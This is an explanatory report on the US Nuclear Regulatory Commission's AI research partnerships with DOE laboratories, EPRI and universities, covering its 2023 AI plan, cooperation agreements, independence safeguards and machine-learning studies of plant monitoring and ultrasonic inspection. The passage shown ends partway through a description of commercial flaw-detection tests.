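# AI research partnerships of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with Department of Energy laboratories, EPRI and universities

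## The regulator, its partners and the 2023 AI plan

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear facilities. Plant operators and reactor designers want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that the NRC oversees, and NRC staff want to use it for their own reading, drafting and analysis. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which runs the agency's research, does most of the work to prepare the NRC for industry's use of AI. It shares part of that work with the national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and universities.

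### What each side wants from shared research

To judge an AI system at a plant, NRC staff need to know early what operators intend to install, and they need practice with similar tools on realistic data. The NRC operates no power reactors itself, but its partners can provide both the information and the practice.

The DOE laboratories do research for the department and, under contract, for the NRC. Idaho, Argonne, Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest have all sent speakers to the public AI workshops that the NRC has held since 2021, according to the agendas on its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page. DOE is interested in AI partly because it could cut costs. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimated how much AI could save in planning and carrying out plant maintenance. It found that planning, the most expensive stage, could be almost fully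 automated, but that carrying out the work was much harder to automate. It estimated that using AI for review tasks alone would save around $4.0 million per reactor unit per year. These estimates are based on worked examples rather than savings recorded at a plant.

Developers also need to know which rules they will face. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* notes that this depends on how the AI is used, so AI that helps prioritise maintenance may fall under different regulations from AI that sets a plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence.

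EPRI is a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, which also funds it. It holds no reactor licences, but many of its funders do, and they benefit if the NRC understands a method before a licensee first asks to use it. At the 2021 workshops, EPRI staff presented work on mining plant maintenance records and on a dictionary of power-industry terms for text-analysis software. Universities provide AI specialists. Mark Fuge of the University of Maryland taught the sessions on machine learning and deep learning theory at the first workshop, and Purdue University has worked with NRC staff on AI that classifies the cybersecurity state of a nuclear system.

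Four technical terms recur in this research. Machine learning means programs that improve at a task from data or experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and records to estimate when equipment will fail, so that technicians can service it when needed instead of on a fixed schedule. Nondestructive examination (NDE) is the search for flaws in a component without damaging it, for example by sending ultrasound through a weld. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, such as a pump, that engineers keep up to date with data from that system so that they can compare its actual behavior with its expected behavior.

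### The strategic plan of May 2023

In fiscal year 2021 the NRC began systematically asking what the industry was planning. It surveyed its own projects, requested comments through the *Federal Register* and held three workshops. It issued a draft plan in July 2022 and the final version, NUREG-2261, in May 2023. The plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has five goals, in order of priority: readiness for regulatory decisions about AI, an internal organisation to review AI applications, stronger partnerships, a workforce that understands AI, and trial "use cases" that give staff experience. The NRC treats readiness as the outcome and the other four goals as preparation for it.

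Partnerships help the NRC prepare for AI use at nuclear plants. The agency planned to use information from outside parties in deciding which of its guides and inspection procedures need changing. It cannot tell which documents to change first unless it knows whether plants intend to use AI for paperwork, weld inspection or reactor control. It also listed fifteen technical topics on which reviewers may need a method of assessment, including explainability, data quality and data drift (a change in incoming data that makes a trained model less reliable). That is a lot for one agency to research alone, and the NRC described partners as "force multipliers" for its resources. It added that some other federal agencies had more experience assessing AI.

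The arrangement is difficult because some of the best-informed parties are also future applicants. Commenting on the draft plan, Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, a reactor vendor, worried that the NRC would demand so many checks and uncertainty studies that AI tools would no longer be worth the cost. He asked for a "more intimate relationship" with potential applicants in discussing future rules. In its *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, the NRC acknowledged the concern about cost and promised to engage industry along with other outside parties, but did not change the plan.

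### Levels of autonomy

NUREG-2261 includes a scale for how much a plant leaves to AI. The NRC did not give a plant example for each level. The protection system at level 0 is the agency's example, and the others below are illustrations, not official classifications.

| Level | Meaning | Example at a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI or autonomy in the system | A protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit |
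| 1: Insight | AI assists people in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Software sorts routine office paperwork |
| 2: Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and acts | Software marks a possible crack in ultrasound data and an inspector decides |
| 3: Operation | AI decides and acts under human supervision | Software moves control rods to offset fuel depletion while operators watch |
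| 4: Fully autonomous | AI operates and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight | AI runs a remote reactor that has no operators |

The protection system is at level 0, even though it operates without human action, because the NRC separates automation from autonomy. In automation, a system follows rules that engineers fixed in advance, while in autonomy, an algorithm trained on data determines when the system acts and what it does. Nuclear plants have relied on automation for decades, and the NRC knows how to regulate it.

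The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is harder to draw because it depends on whether an AI output "could affect" safety. Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, told the agency in 2022 that the company's product was already running at level 1, and that one could argue almost any plant system, even a search tool, might affect safety. He mentioned AI in the corrective action program, which plants use to log problems and get them fixed. The software only handles reports, but if it files a serious fault as a trivial one, the repair may come late. The NRC agreed that clarity would help but would not say which applications need approval. It replied that the levels might evolve and that the plan was not guidance for applicants.

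In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), researchers outside the NRC described the agency's 2023 AI plan as the most significant guidance on AI governance in the sector that they knew of. It may well be, but it is a work plan for NRC staff, and applicants cannot satisfy a requirement by citing it.

A reviewer would also consider factors other than autonomy. At a workshop in September 2023, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis listed seven in *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (2023), including the safety significance of the task, how well people can follow the system's reasoning, and whether the model stays fixed after approval or keeps updating. A level 2 system that keeps updating could plausibly need closer review than a level 3 system with a minor task and a fixed model.

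### The tasks that involve partners

In September 2023, the NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* set out dated tasks for the five goals. Three of the tasks directly concern research partners. The NRC gave the dates in fiscal quarters, which appear here as calendar months (fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023).

| Task | Milestone | Planned dates |
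|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Domestic partnerships | Take part in cooperative research on keeping light-water reactors running | Monthly, ongoing |
| 3.1 Domestic partnerships | Write a plan for partnerships with universities | October 2023 to March 2024 |
| 5.1 Pilot studies with industry | Choose a strategy for finding pilots; form working groups | January to June 2025 |
| 5.1 Pilot studies with industry | Run the tests | July 2025 to September 2027 |
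| 5.1 Pilot studies with industry | Document the lessons | October 2026 to September 2027 |
| 5.4 Research funding | Plan AI work in the Future-Focused Research program | July to December 2023 |
| 5.4 Research funding | Plan AI work in the university grant program | April to September 2024 |

Task 3.1 relies on two memoranda of understanding (MOUs), non-binding statements of how the NRC will cooperate with EPRI and with DOE. The NRC foresaw no difficulties with the task, which also covers exchanges with agencies that face similar problems, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration.

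NRC staff were less confident about the pilots in task 5.1. Licensees, applicants, research organisations and laboratories were to develop test cases with the staff, who would learn from them what a real review involves. But the staff could not choose sensible cases until companies had told them how they planned to use AI, which was covered by a separate task (1.4). The staff warned that limited engagement from industry might cause delay. Testing runs to the last quarter of the five-year plan, so guidance written within those five years could draw only on early results.

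Some in industry did want joint work of this kind. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records a request for "regulatory sandboxes", isolated test environments in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses of AI together.

For task 5.4, the NRC was concerned that university researchers might propose AI projects of little use to a nuclear regulator, so it planned to explain its needs to faculty. All the dates were estimates, and the NRC called those for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 especially uncertain. The dates come from Revision 0 of the project plan, and the agency had issued a Revision 1 by November 2024.

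### The 2024 assessment of the rules

Task 1.1 of the project plan was to assess whether existing regulations and guides could accommodate AI. The NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, which started work in June 2023. The final report, published in October 2024, covered NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting those regulations.

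The institute started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the institute checked whether AI could fall within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help in evaluating AI. Analysts found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most one in seven of the guides, and then checked the regulations for conflicts on the same points.

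They sorted the gaps into eight categories. The largest covers guides on periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which assume that a person does the work. A similar category covers other manual actions. Guides on special computations give too little help in judging a machine learning result. Guides on testing before and during start-up may omit tests that AI needs, such as deliberate software malfunctions. Guides on software for safety-related uses are adequate for what they cover but may need a supplement. Radiation protection guides reserve certain tasks for certified professionals, while companies may want language models to do some of them. Training guides do not settle whether operators should still learn controls that AI normally handles. Guides on keeping the control room habitable in an accident would need to emphasize protecting equipment instead if nobody worked there.

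The regulations raised fewer problems. Most require an action without specifying who performs it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are the rules on emergency core cooling (the systems that cool the fuel after a loss of coolant) and fracture toughness (the resistance of metal to cracking), which require physics-based models.

The NRC concludes that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI. That is fair in that few rules forbid AI, but less so for review, because the guides often do not describe what good evidence would look like for computations, testing and monitoring. These are areas where plants are most interested in AI and where the NRC's partners do much of their research.

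The institute recommended general guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and AI-based calculations, and advised against rewriting guides one at a time. It also recommended a study of other agencies' practice and a pilot program. An NRC working group took up these proposals. In September 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported the group's view that each technical area should choose the kind of document that suits it, from a desk guide for inspectors to a universal regulatory guide on AI. The group ranked new rulemaking, reliance on industry consensus standards and making no change among the least attractive options. It also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers cannot easily tell when an application is complete.

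### The FY26 plan

On 29 September 2025 the NRC released a second document with almost the same name, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Flanders, its chief AI officer. Its goals are to make staff more productive, to prepare them to use AI tools, and to build the computing systems, data and skills behind those tools. Its examples include summarising meeting transcripts, preparing for inspections and helping staff to review licence renewals. The NRC (2025) presented the plan as its response to a White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI.

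*Advancing the Use of Artificial Intelligence at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Furstenau, 2024) responded to a request from the NRC's chair to find out how AI could help the agency do its job. Staff identified 61 possible applications and recommended AI for 36 of them.

The FY26 plan has no goal on research partners and does not mention EPRI, the DOE laboratories or universities. In it, the NRC promises to cooperate with other agencies on data and credits the General Services Administration with help on its internal AI program. Flanders's remark that "dedicated R&D funding is not established" concerns trials of productivity and knowledge-management tools inside the NRC, not research with outside bodies.

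The newer plan probably does not replace the 2023 plan, NUREG-2261. It does not withdraw or amend the earlier plan, and it has no counterpart to that plan's autonomy levels or partnership tasks. Three months before the newer plan's release, *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* (Hall and Bales, 2025) labelled the 2023 plan the agency's "external" AI strategy, with the MOUs as its means of partnership. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page explains that, since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) as its term for the same systems. That page lists only the FY26 document as the agency's AI strategic plan. But the NRC's page about preparing for industry's use of the technology, updated in November 2026, still refers to the project plan that grew out of NUREG-2261 and describes recent workshops on carrying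 it out. The 2023 plan runs until the end of September 2027.

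## What the agreements with EPRI and the Department of Energy say

The partnerships in the 2023 plan depend on agreements that the NRC had already signed. The oldest is with EPRI. The two first signed it in 1997 and renewed it for five years in September 2021, according to RadWaste Monitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*. The 2021 text, the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperative Nuclear Safety Research*, says that the two do research for different purposes but can use the same data and results, so sharing saves money and avoids duplicate work.

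### How a joint project with EPRI works

The NRC and EPRI first look for topics that would benefit the public and that interest both the NRC and the industry. They consider whether the results would be usable and timely, how much the work would add to plant safety and security, how much it would reduce risk, and whether pooling resources would help. A joint project goes ahead only if they then agree on the objectives, scope, method, quality assurance and division of labour.

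The director of the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research and EPRI's chief nuclear officer approve each project. Staff then write an addendum that sets out the project's goals and the work each side will do. Where appropriate, the addendum also covers contractors, costs, the schedule, intellectual property and confidentiality. The MOU is not binding, but the parties can make an individual addendum legally binding.

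Program managers run the project, sometimes with a technical review group of NRC staff and EPRI employees. The two senior managers meet formally at least once a year to discuss research strategy, and they normally confer twice a year to settle conflicts. The 2021 text also lets staff hold "research exchanges" without an addendum, for example to look for future topics or support a working group. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperative Nuclear Safety Research* signed in 2016 had no such clause. Exchanges still need senior management's support, and staff should write an addendum once the work requires commitments from the two organisations.

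The MOU provides no money. Under the addendum that covers AI, each side pays its own costs. An NRC spokesperson told RadWaste Monitor that the parties could fund individual projects separately. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research had about $41.5 million for outside contracts on all subjects in 2021.

Either side can leave a project with 30 days' written notice, whether because funds have run out, a contractor has done poor work or priorities have changed. The other side may continue alone and has sole control over the results it obtains after that date.

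### AI in the EPRI addenda

The 2021 MOU came with six addenda. AI shares one of them, "Advanced Nuclear Technologies and Data Science", with new kinds of fuel and reactor. The NRC and EPRI named five areas of possible cooperation on AI:

1. Explainable and trustworthy AI, including technical standards and checks on robustness. The parties mention AI in digital twins, predictive maintenance, NDE, operating experience (records of events, failures and near misses), automated control, simulation, and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and what they would lead to.
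2. Possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry.
3. Consistent datasets for developing models, a common technical vocabulary, and a repository of shared data and tools.
4. Data analysis, visualisation and decision-support tools, partly to reduce regulatory uncertainty and speed up decisions.
5. Training and staff development.

The parties call these examples and set no budget, timetable or list of studies for any of them. The addendum therefore shows what the NRC and EPRI were willing to work on together in 2021, but not what they later did.

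A separate addendum on plant modernisation and advanced reactors also covers digital twins. Under it, the parties exchange information to find technical gaps that could affect regulatory decisions about digital twins. Joint work may cover twins used in design, fabrication, maintenance and operation, as well as machine learning methods for judging how well components perform. The addendum also includes sensors for monitoring equipment condition. Another addendum, on ageing materials, covers NDE in general, so a project on AI that reads ultrasound scans could fall under that addendum or the one on data science.

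### The data agreement with DOE

In 2021 the NRC also signed an MOU with DOE on operating experience and the software used to analyse it. The NRC's partner at DOE is the office responsible for environment, health and safety, which tracks how safely contractors run the department's operations. It is not the Office of Nuclear Energy, which supports reactor development.

Under the NRC's *Cooperation in the Area of Operating Experience and Applications of Data Analytics*, the NRC and DOE may share records of equipment failures, injuries, releases of hazardous substances and accident precursors (events that could have led to an accident). They may also share analysis tools, including machine learning and natural language processing, which allows software to sort and search written reports. For example, an NRC analyst could try a program that DOE had built to find patterns in its own incident reports.

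Designated officials must meet at least once a year to review progress, consider new topics, agree on priorities and decide whether to continue existing work. The staff involved planned to meet more often. *Cooperation in the area of Operating Experience and Applications of Data Analysis*, by Humberstone and Gonzalez, described quarterly meetings, an annual workshop and a shared online account for data and tools. NRC and DOE staff had been meeting since July 2020 and held their first meeting under the MOU on 16 July 2021.

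The MOU does not allow one agency to provide goods or services to the other. Before DOE could build an analysis tool for the NRC, the two would have to sign a separate interagency agreement under the Economy Act, a law that lets federal agencies buy from one another. That agreement would specify the scope, the quality requirements, who manages the contract and who pays. Like the EPRI MOU, the data MOU is not binding and commits no funds.

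### What Addendum 4 adds to the 2019 innovation MOU

The NRC's broader agreement with DOE is the *Memorandum of Understanding Between DOE and NRC on Nuclear Energy Innovation* (2019), under which the agencies would share expertise and computing resources to bring advanced nuclear technologies into use faster. The memorandum focused on new reactors, but Addendum 4, which DOE signed on 27 April 2021, extended the cooperation to plants already running.

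The NRC cooperates with the Department of Energy through the department's Light Water Reactor Sustainability program, which studies how to keep existing plants operating longer, reliably and at lower cost. The NRC's addendum *Cooperative Nuclear Safety Research Related to Light Water Reactor Sustainability* covers the program's five research areas: materials, plant modernisation, flexible operation (such as supplying energy to industry), risk analysis and physical security. The addendum does not mention AI, but it covers "advanced condition-monitoring technologies" for more automated plants, and AI that looks for early signs of equipment failure would fit that description.

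DOE agreed to let NRC staff observe its research and technology demonstrations. In return, the NRC provides current information about its rules, reviews and research needs. The addendum requires no written project reports. The NRC may not recommend a specific reactor design or plant modification, or take part in choosing between concepts.

The cooperation was active in April 2025. *NRC Collaboration with DOE on Light Water Reactor Sustainability (LWRS) Program* (Araguas, 2025) described monthly meetings on materials between the NRC, the DOE laboratories and EPRI. NRC and laboratory staff also met monthly on risk analysis and quarterly on security. Araguas listed several resulting reports, including one on monitoring the condition of plant components.

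### Does shared research compromise the regulator?

A regulator may find it hard to reject a method it helped to develop, or may end up studying only the questions that suit the industry. The NRC and DOE acknowledged the risk in Addendum 2 to the innovation MOU, where they wrote that their cooperation had to protect the NRC's independence "to avoid compromising its regulatory role".

The EPRI MOU has the most detailed safeguards. The parties may jointly check that data are sound, but they may not jointly draw conclusions from the data or decide how the data apply to a regulation or guide. The NRC must do any regulatory analysis separately. EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC, and it needs written approval from the director of the research office to publish any statement that the NRC endorses a joint project. Nothing that NRC staff do in a joint project binds the agency when it writes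 rules or decides on licences.

These safeguards mostly apply after the parties have collected the data, and industry could influence the research before then. A subject that the NRC considers urgent cannot become a joint project if EPRI does not want to study it. The NRC could study the subject alone through its own research program, but it would bear the full cost and might lack data from plants. EPRI could also withdraw from a project partway through.

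Dependence on industry data is a particular problem for AI. If plant operators supply both the ultrasound scans that train a model and the scans that test it, and both sets contain few examples of a rare type of crack, the test may overstate the model's accuracy. A separate NRC analysis of the same scans might not reveal the problem, because it would have the same shortage of examples.

Data and conclusions are also hard to separate. In their addendum on risk assessment, the NRC and EPRI agreed to develop "consensus guidance" on methods. The NRC can still reject a result obtained with those methods, but to choose a method, the parties have to judge what counts as adequate evidence. They would have to make the same kind of judgment to agree on a way to test whether an AI system is robust.

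Outsiders can check little of this while a project is under way. EPRI can give the NRC proprietary reports with an affidavit explaining why they should stay confidential. The NRC also withholds data from the joint work until the final report is public. Before then, neither side can publish non-public results in a journal or present them at a conference without written approval from both senior managers. Once the final products are ready, each side may distribute them freely, but EPRI's proprietary information remains protected.

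The parties generally close project meetings to the public when participants will discuss proprietary information or might disclose preliminary findings. However, the NRC listed a two-day exchange with EPRI on reactor materials in June 2026 as an observation meeting, which the public can attend. The agency's Office of the Inspector General found little guidance on informal, non-public meetings with outside parties and said that the agency relied too heavily on individual employees to conduct them properly (NRC OIG, 2022). That finding was about such meetings in general, not specifically about research under the MOU.

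The NRC's *Rules of Interaction with External Light Water Reactor Sustainability (LWRS) Working Groups* gives staff more specific instructions for exchanges with DOE under Addendum 4. It bars them from discussing trade secrets, unreleased policy or non-public details of current reviews and inspections, and from sharing information that could give someone an unfair advantage in developing a product for industry. Staff should consider a public meeting when the subject is connected to a regulatory decision or when outside interest is likely to be high.

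The NRC would still face industry influence if it worked alone, because its reviewers would first see much of the relevant plant data in an application from a company that wants approval. Joint research gives them a chance to find weaknesses earlier. The safeguards protect the NRC's formal decisions but do much less to protect its choice of research questions.

### The dispute over Addendum 9

An argument about the NRC's independence began in late 2025, but it concerned how the NRC reviews reactors that DOE has already authorised, not AI research. The NRC's *Addendum No. 9 to the Memorandum of Understanding* does not mention AI. Its closest provision covers sharing information on computer codes that calculate how reactors behave.

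The agencies completed the addendum on 24 October 2025 and posted it on 3 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC, DOE update MOU* (2025). The addendum helps carry out four executive orders that President Trump issued that May. DOE is authorising privately funded test reactors under a pilot program. The NRC is to offer a faster review if a developer later seeks a licence for a design that DOE has authorised and tested, and that has been shown to work safely. Reviewers would focus on new risks, such as those from design changes, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed" by DOE. Morgan Lewis' *US Agencies Expand Cooperation to Accelerate Advanced Nuclear Development* (2025) traces this language to section 5(d) of Executive Order 14300.

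Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that some scientists and former regulators warned the plan could endanger public health. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the plan made the NRC subservient to DOE and called it "yet another dangerous slide away from independent safety regulation". Congress had separated the agencies' roles in 1974, giving the NRC regulation of civilian nuclear facilities and DOE nuclear research.

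The NRC says it will still do its own reviews. The NRC (2026) said it would use insights from DOE's work to avoid duplication and would focus on the risks of commercialising a design. *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants* (Groom, 2025) told staff that the NRC had no part in DOE's decisions and would observe DOE's process only when a developer asked. In *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026), Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel now at Morgan Lewis, said the NRC's licensing process was "not being displaced". The NRC later drafted guidance for applicants. According to Mondaq's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance*, the draft would leave licensing requirements unchanged, and the NRC would decide how far DOE's material met them.

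These replies show that the NRC keeps the final decision on a licence, but not how much its reviewers will examine for themselves, which is the critics' main concern. NRC employees will not always be just observers, since Addendum 9 allows the agency to lend staff to DOE to help with DOE's own reviews. The EPRI MOU requires the NRC to analyse shared data separately before using them in regulation, whereas Addendum 9 allows it to rely on DOE's safety analysis. That reliance could affect AI indirectly, if DOE authorised a reactor with AI in its controls and the NRC did not examine that part again.

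### Are the agreements still in force?

The EPRI MOU and the DOE data MOU have both passed their original end dates.

| Agreement | Last signed | Original end date |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI MOU and its AI addendum | September 2021 | 30 September 2026 |
| DOE data MOU | 8 June 2021 | June 2026 |
| Innovation MOU, Addendum 4 | 27 April 2021 | None stated |
| Innovation MOU, Addendum 9 | 24 October 2025 | Indefinite |

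The parties could extend either of the expired terms in writing. No public notice of a renewal is known, so it is unclear whether either MOU is still in effect.

It is unclear from the NRC's public lists whether either MOU was renewed. The NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) contains only an agreement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, but the stored version dates from 29 April, before either MOU was due to end. In 2021 the NRC and EPRI renewed their MOU two days before it expired, so a list from April would probably not show a renewal. The lists are also incomplete. *Memoranda of Understanding* (2025) omits Addendum 9, although the NRC updated that page in August 2026, and *Memoranda of Understanding* (2021) omits the DOE data MOU.

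The NRC and EPRI remained in contact on AI into 2026. Robert Austin, EPRI's contact for AI under the 2021 addendum, spoke at an NRC symposium in March. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) presents a plan for a secure AI platform that utilities and vendors could share. The NRC's reorganisation plan of April 2026 kept the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which manages the EPRI agreement. The talk and the reorganisation plan both came before the MOU's end date, so neither is evidence of a renewal.

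The agencies added Addendum 9 to the innovation MOU in October 2025, which suggests that they still considered the MOU active.

If the EPRI MOU has lapsed, joint work could have continued, because the parties could fund projects separately. Federal rules on confidential information would also still apply. But the bans on joint conclusions and implied endorsement are terms of the MOU, so staff who still work with EPRI may no longer have those written limits unless the parties have put them in another document.

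## Research on plant monitoring, predictive maintenance and inspection

The NRC was funding research on AI at operating plants before it wrote its 2023 plan. Idaho National Laboratory finished one such project in September 2021, and the NRC published it in February 2022 as *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Ma, Bao and colleagues, 2022). The report reviews the data that AI could learn from, above all operating experience from individual plants and from national and international collections. The team, which included a researcher from the University of Idaho, also surveyed the industry (Ma, Bao and colleagues, *U.S. Nuclear Industry Survey on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). The project explored possible uses of AI, and later research tested models on particular fans, pumps and welds.

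### From sensor to work order

Fixed maintenance schedules can create unnecessary work. When Argonne National Laboratory worked with a nuclear utility on feedwater pumps, earlier maintenance experience indicated that crews were overhauling pumps that still ran within specification. Predictive maintenance aims to avoid this and to identify pumps that are wearing out early.

Sensors record quantities such as vibration, temperature, pressure and flow. A model that has learned the normal pattern then estimates what each reading should be under current conditions. If the difference between the estimate and the reading exceeds a set threshold, the software raises an alert. An engineer decides whether the alert is real, looks for the cause and judges how urgent it is. The plant issues a work order and sends a technician only after this review.

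At an NRC meeting in May 2026, the equipment company Curtiss-Wright described a case from an unnamed power plant. Monitoring software detected a rise of about 20°F in the oil temperature of a bearing, and monitoring staff alerted the plant. The control system showed an oil pump running, but staff at the pump found that it had tripped without an alarm. They started a second pump and the temperature fell.

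Idaho National Laboratory reported that plants detect so many anomalies each day that a significant number wait days or weeks for someone to examine them. A model that adds false alerts to the queue could delay the repair of a real fault.

NRC rules require plants to test certain pumps and valves periodically and to check that maintenance is effective. Iyengar (2026) said in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* that the NRC was studying continuous monitoring of check valves as an alternative to quarterly tests. This raises the question of whether a plant can safely skip a scheduled test because a model has detected no problem.

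### Tests on plant equipment

Idaho National Laboratory's *Subtle Process Anomalies Detection Using Machine Learning Methods* describes a study of fan cooling units. The researchers first tried two methods that group similar readings or isolate unusual ones, but dropped both because they raised too many false alarms. They then used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that takes account of the order of past readings.

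The LSTM model gave eight days' warning before one unit failed. It also detected a sensor failure two days ahead. The model missed a second unit's failure about two weeks after the first. With one unit out of service, three fans were running instead of four, and the model had not learned what normal operation looked like in that state. Two unit failures are too few to estimate a detection rate. The study belongs to DOE's Light Water Reactor Sustainability program, whose research NRC staff may observe under Addendum 4.

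Data drift can also have more ordinary causes, such as river or lake water warming in summer, which changes the readings of a plant's cooling system even when nothing is wrong. Godbole, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System*, using data from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility outside the NRC's jurisdiction. They estimated how each reading varied with the environment, subtracted that effect and searched the remainder for outliers. They also matched the outliers to work orders and operator logs to separate faults from planned outages. The outliers agreed with visible disturbances in the data, but they published no false-alarm rate.

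Anomalies are even harder to detect during start-ups and power changes. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues expect current methods to work well at stable full power, because plants run that way most of the time and have plenty of data from it.

An engineer also needs a reason to act on an alert. Idaho National Laboratory worked on this with the utility PSEG, using the circulating water systems at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting software, VIPER. VIPER shows a diagnosis, the readings that most influenced it and how those readings compare with past ones. An engineer can check, for example, whether an abnormal temperature difference supports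 a diagnosis of fouling. Users can also ask questions about the results through a language model. DOE funded the work, and the team tested VIPER's usability with PSEG staff and other specialists. Such tests cannot replace a measurement of accuracy, because users may trust a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

### Digital twins and the NRC's own pump model

The NRC has funded reports on digital twins since 2021. Its first project surveyed the technology and identified regulated activities it might affect, according to the NRC's 2022 summary. Later reports, listed on the NRC's *Digital Twins* page, cover sensors, security and condition monitoring.

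In May 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and NRC staff published a joint report funded by the NRC. *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) examines two possible uses of these tools. The first is for reactor coolant pumps in today's plants, where a digital twin would follow bearing temperature, motor vibration and flow to detect the start of a leak in the pump's thermal barrier. The second is for heat pipes, sealed tubes with no moving parts that some planned microreactors would use to carry heat from the core.

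The report identifies three main gaps:

- **Uncertainty.** Sensors and models both make errors, and developers have to show how large the combined error could be.
- **Validation.** For safety-significant uses, a twin built from data may also have to be consistent with engineering codes and standards.
- **Explainability.** Operators and NRC reviewers need to understand why a model reached its prediction.

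Digital twins are especially hard to validate because plants replace important parts before they fail, which leaves little data on failures. A twin may match years of readings from a healthy pump and still be wrong about a failing one. For microreactor heat pipes, there is no operating fleet to supply data on either healthy or failing parts.

NRC staff have also built their own model. For *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (2025), Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues used a training simulator of a boiling water reactor to produce data on its recirculation pumps. One network learned to reproduce seven measurements from four hours of normal full-power operation, and a large error signalled an anomaly. A second network then classified the anomaly as one of six faults, such as a failed seal.

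The pair detected and correctly identified the fault in all 27 test runs, on average 7.4 seconds after it began. The staff first had to double the alarm threshold because the original sometimes flagged normal operation, although a higher threshold makes small faults easier to miss. They then tried a seventh fault, a leak in a heat exchanger tube, and performance fell because the seven measurements did not capture the leak well.

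The staff never tested the model on data from a real plant, and every simulated fault began suddenly. Predictive maintenance mostly concerns slow wear, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model would perform in that role. The study did give the agency's engineers practice in finding such weaknesses, which was one of its aims.

In February 2026 the NRC published a method for deciding how closely to examine a monitoring system. Iyengar explained that reviewers would consider how important the monitored component is to safety, how proven the technology is, what would happen if the system were wrong, and whether it describes, diagnoses or predicts. A model that forecasts wear on a safety-related pump would get more scrutiny than one that displays the temperature of an office chiller.

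### Machine learning for ultrasonic examination

Inspectors look for cracks inside thick metal by sending high-frequency sound into it and recording what returns. Cracks reflect or scatter the sound, but weld edges and harmless manufacturing irregularities can too. In the lid of a pressurised water reactor, 60 to 80 tubes pass through openings called head penetrations. Scans of these penetrations produce the equivalent of about four miles of data, nearly all of it unremarkable. Analysts review the data in shifts while the reactor is shut down, and fatigue can cause mistakes.

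Developers want AI to screen the scans and mark regions for an inspector to judge. Training such a model is difficult because real cracks are rare. Laboratories therefore cut notches in metal or grow cracks by repeated heating and cooling, and software developers add "virtual flaws", artificial crack signals, to real scans. *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* (Watson, 2026) presents EPRI's work on generating ultrasonic data with deep learning. A model trained on artificial flaws may learn to recognise them but miss natural ones.

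The NRC has funded Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories to test machine learning for analysing inspection data. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a stainless-steel plate with saw cuts and tested it on a pipe section with fatigue cracks. It recognised none of the 128 images that contained a crack, but its accuracy was still 73% because it correctly passed all 352 images without one. A network trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flawed images from another pipe section, which had both cracks and saw cuts. Good performance on one specimen may therefore not carry over to another.

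The laboratories mainly tested Box, a commercial system from the Finnish company Trueflaw. They scanned mock-ups of dissimilar metal welds, which join different metals where a pipe meets a nozzle. Most specimens were 12 to 14 inches across. Their flaws were mainly thermal fatigue cracks, plus a few notches made by electrical discharge. The team collected the scans by the same procedure used for the vendor's training data, which should have helped the software. A senior inspector then compared every mark with the known flaws.

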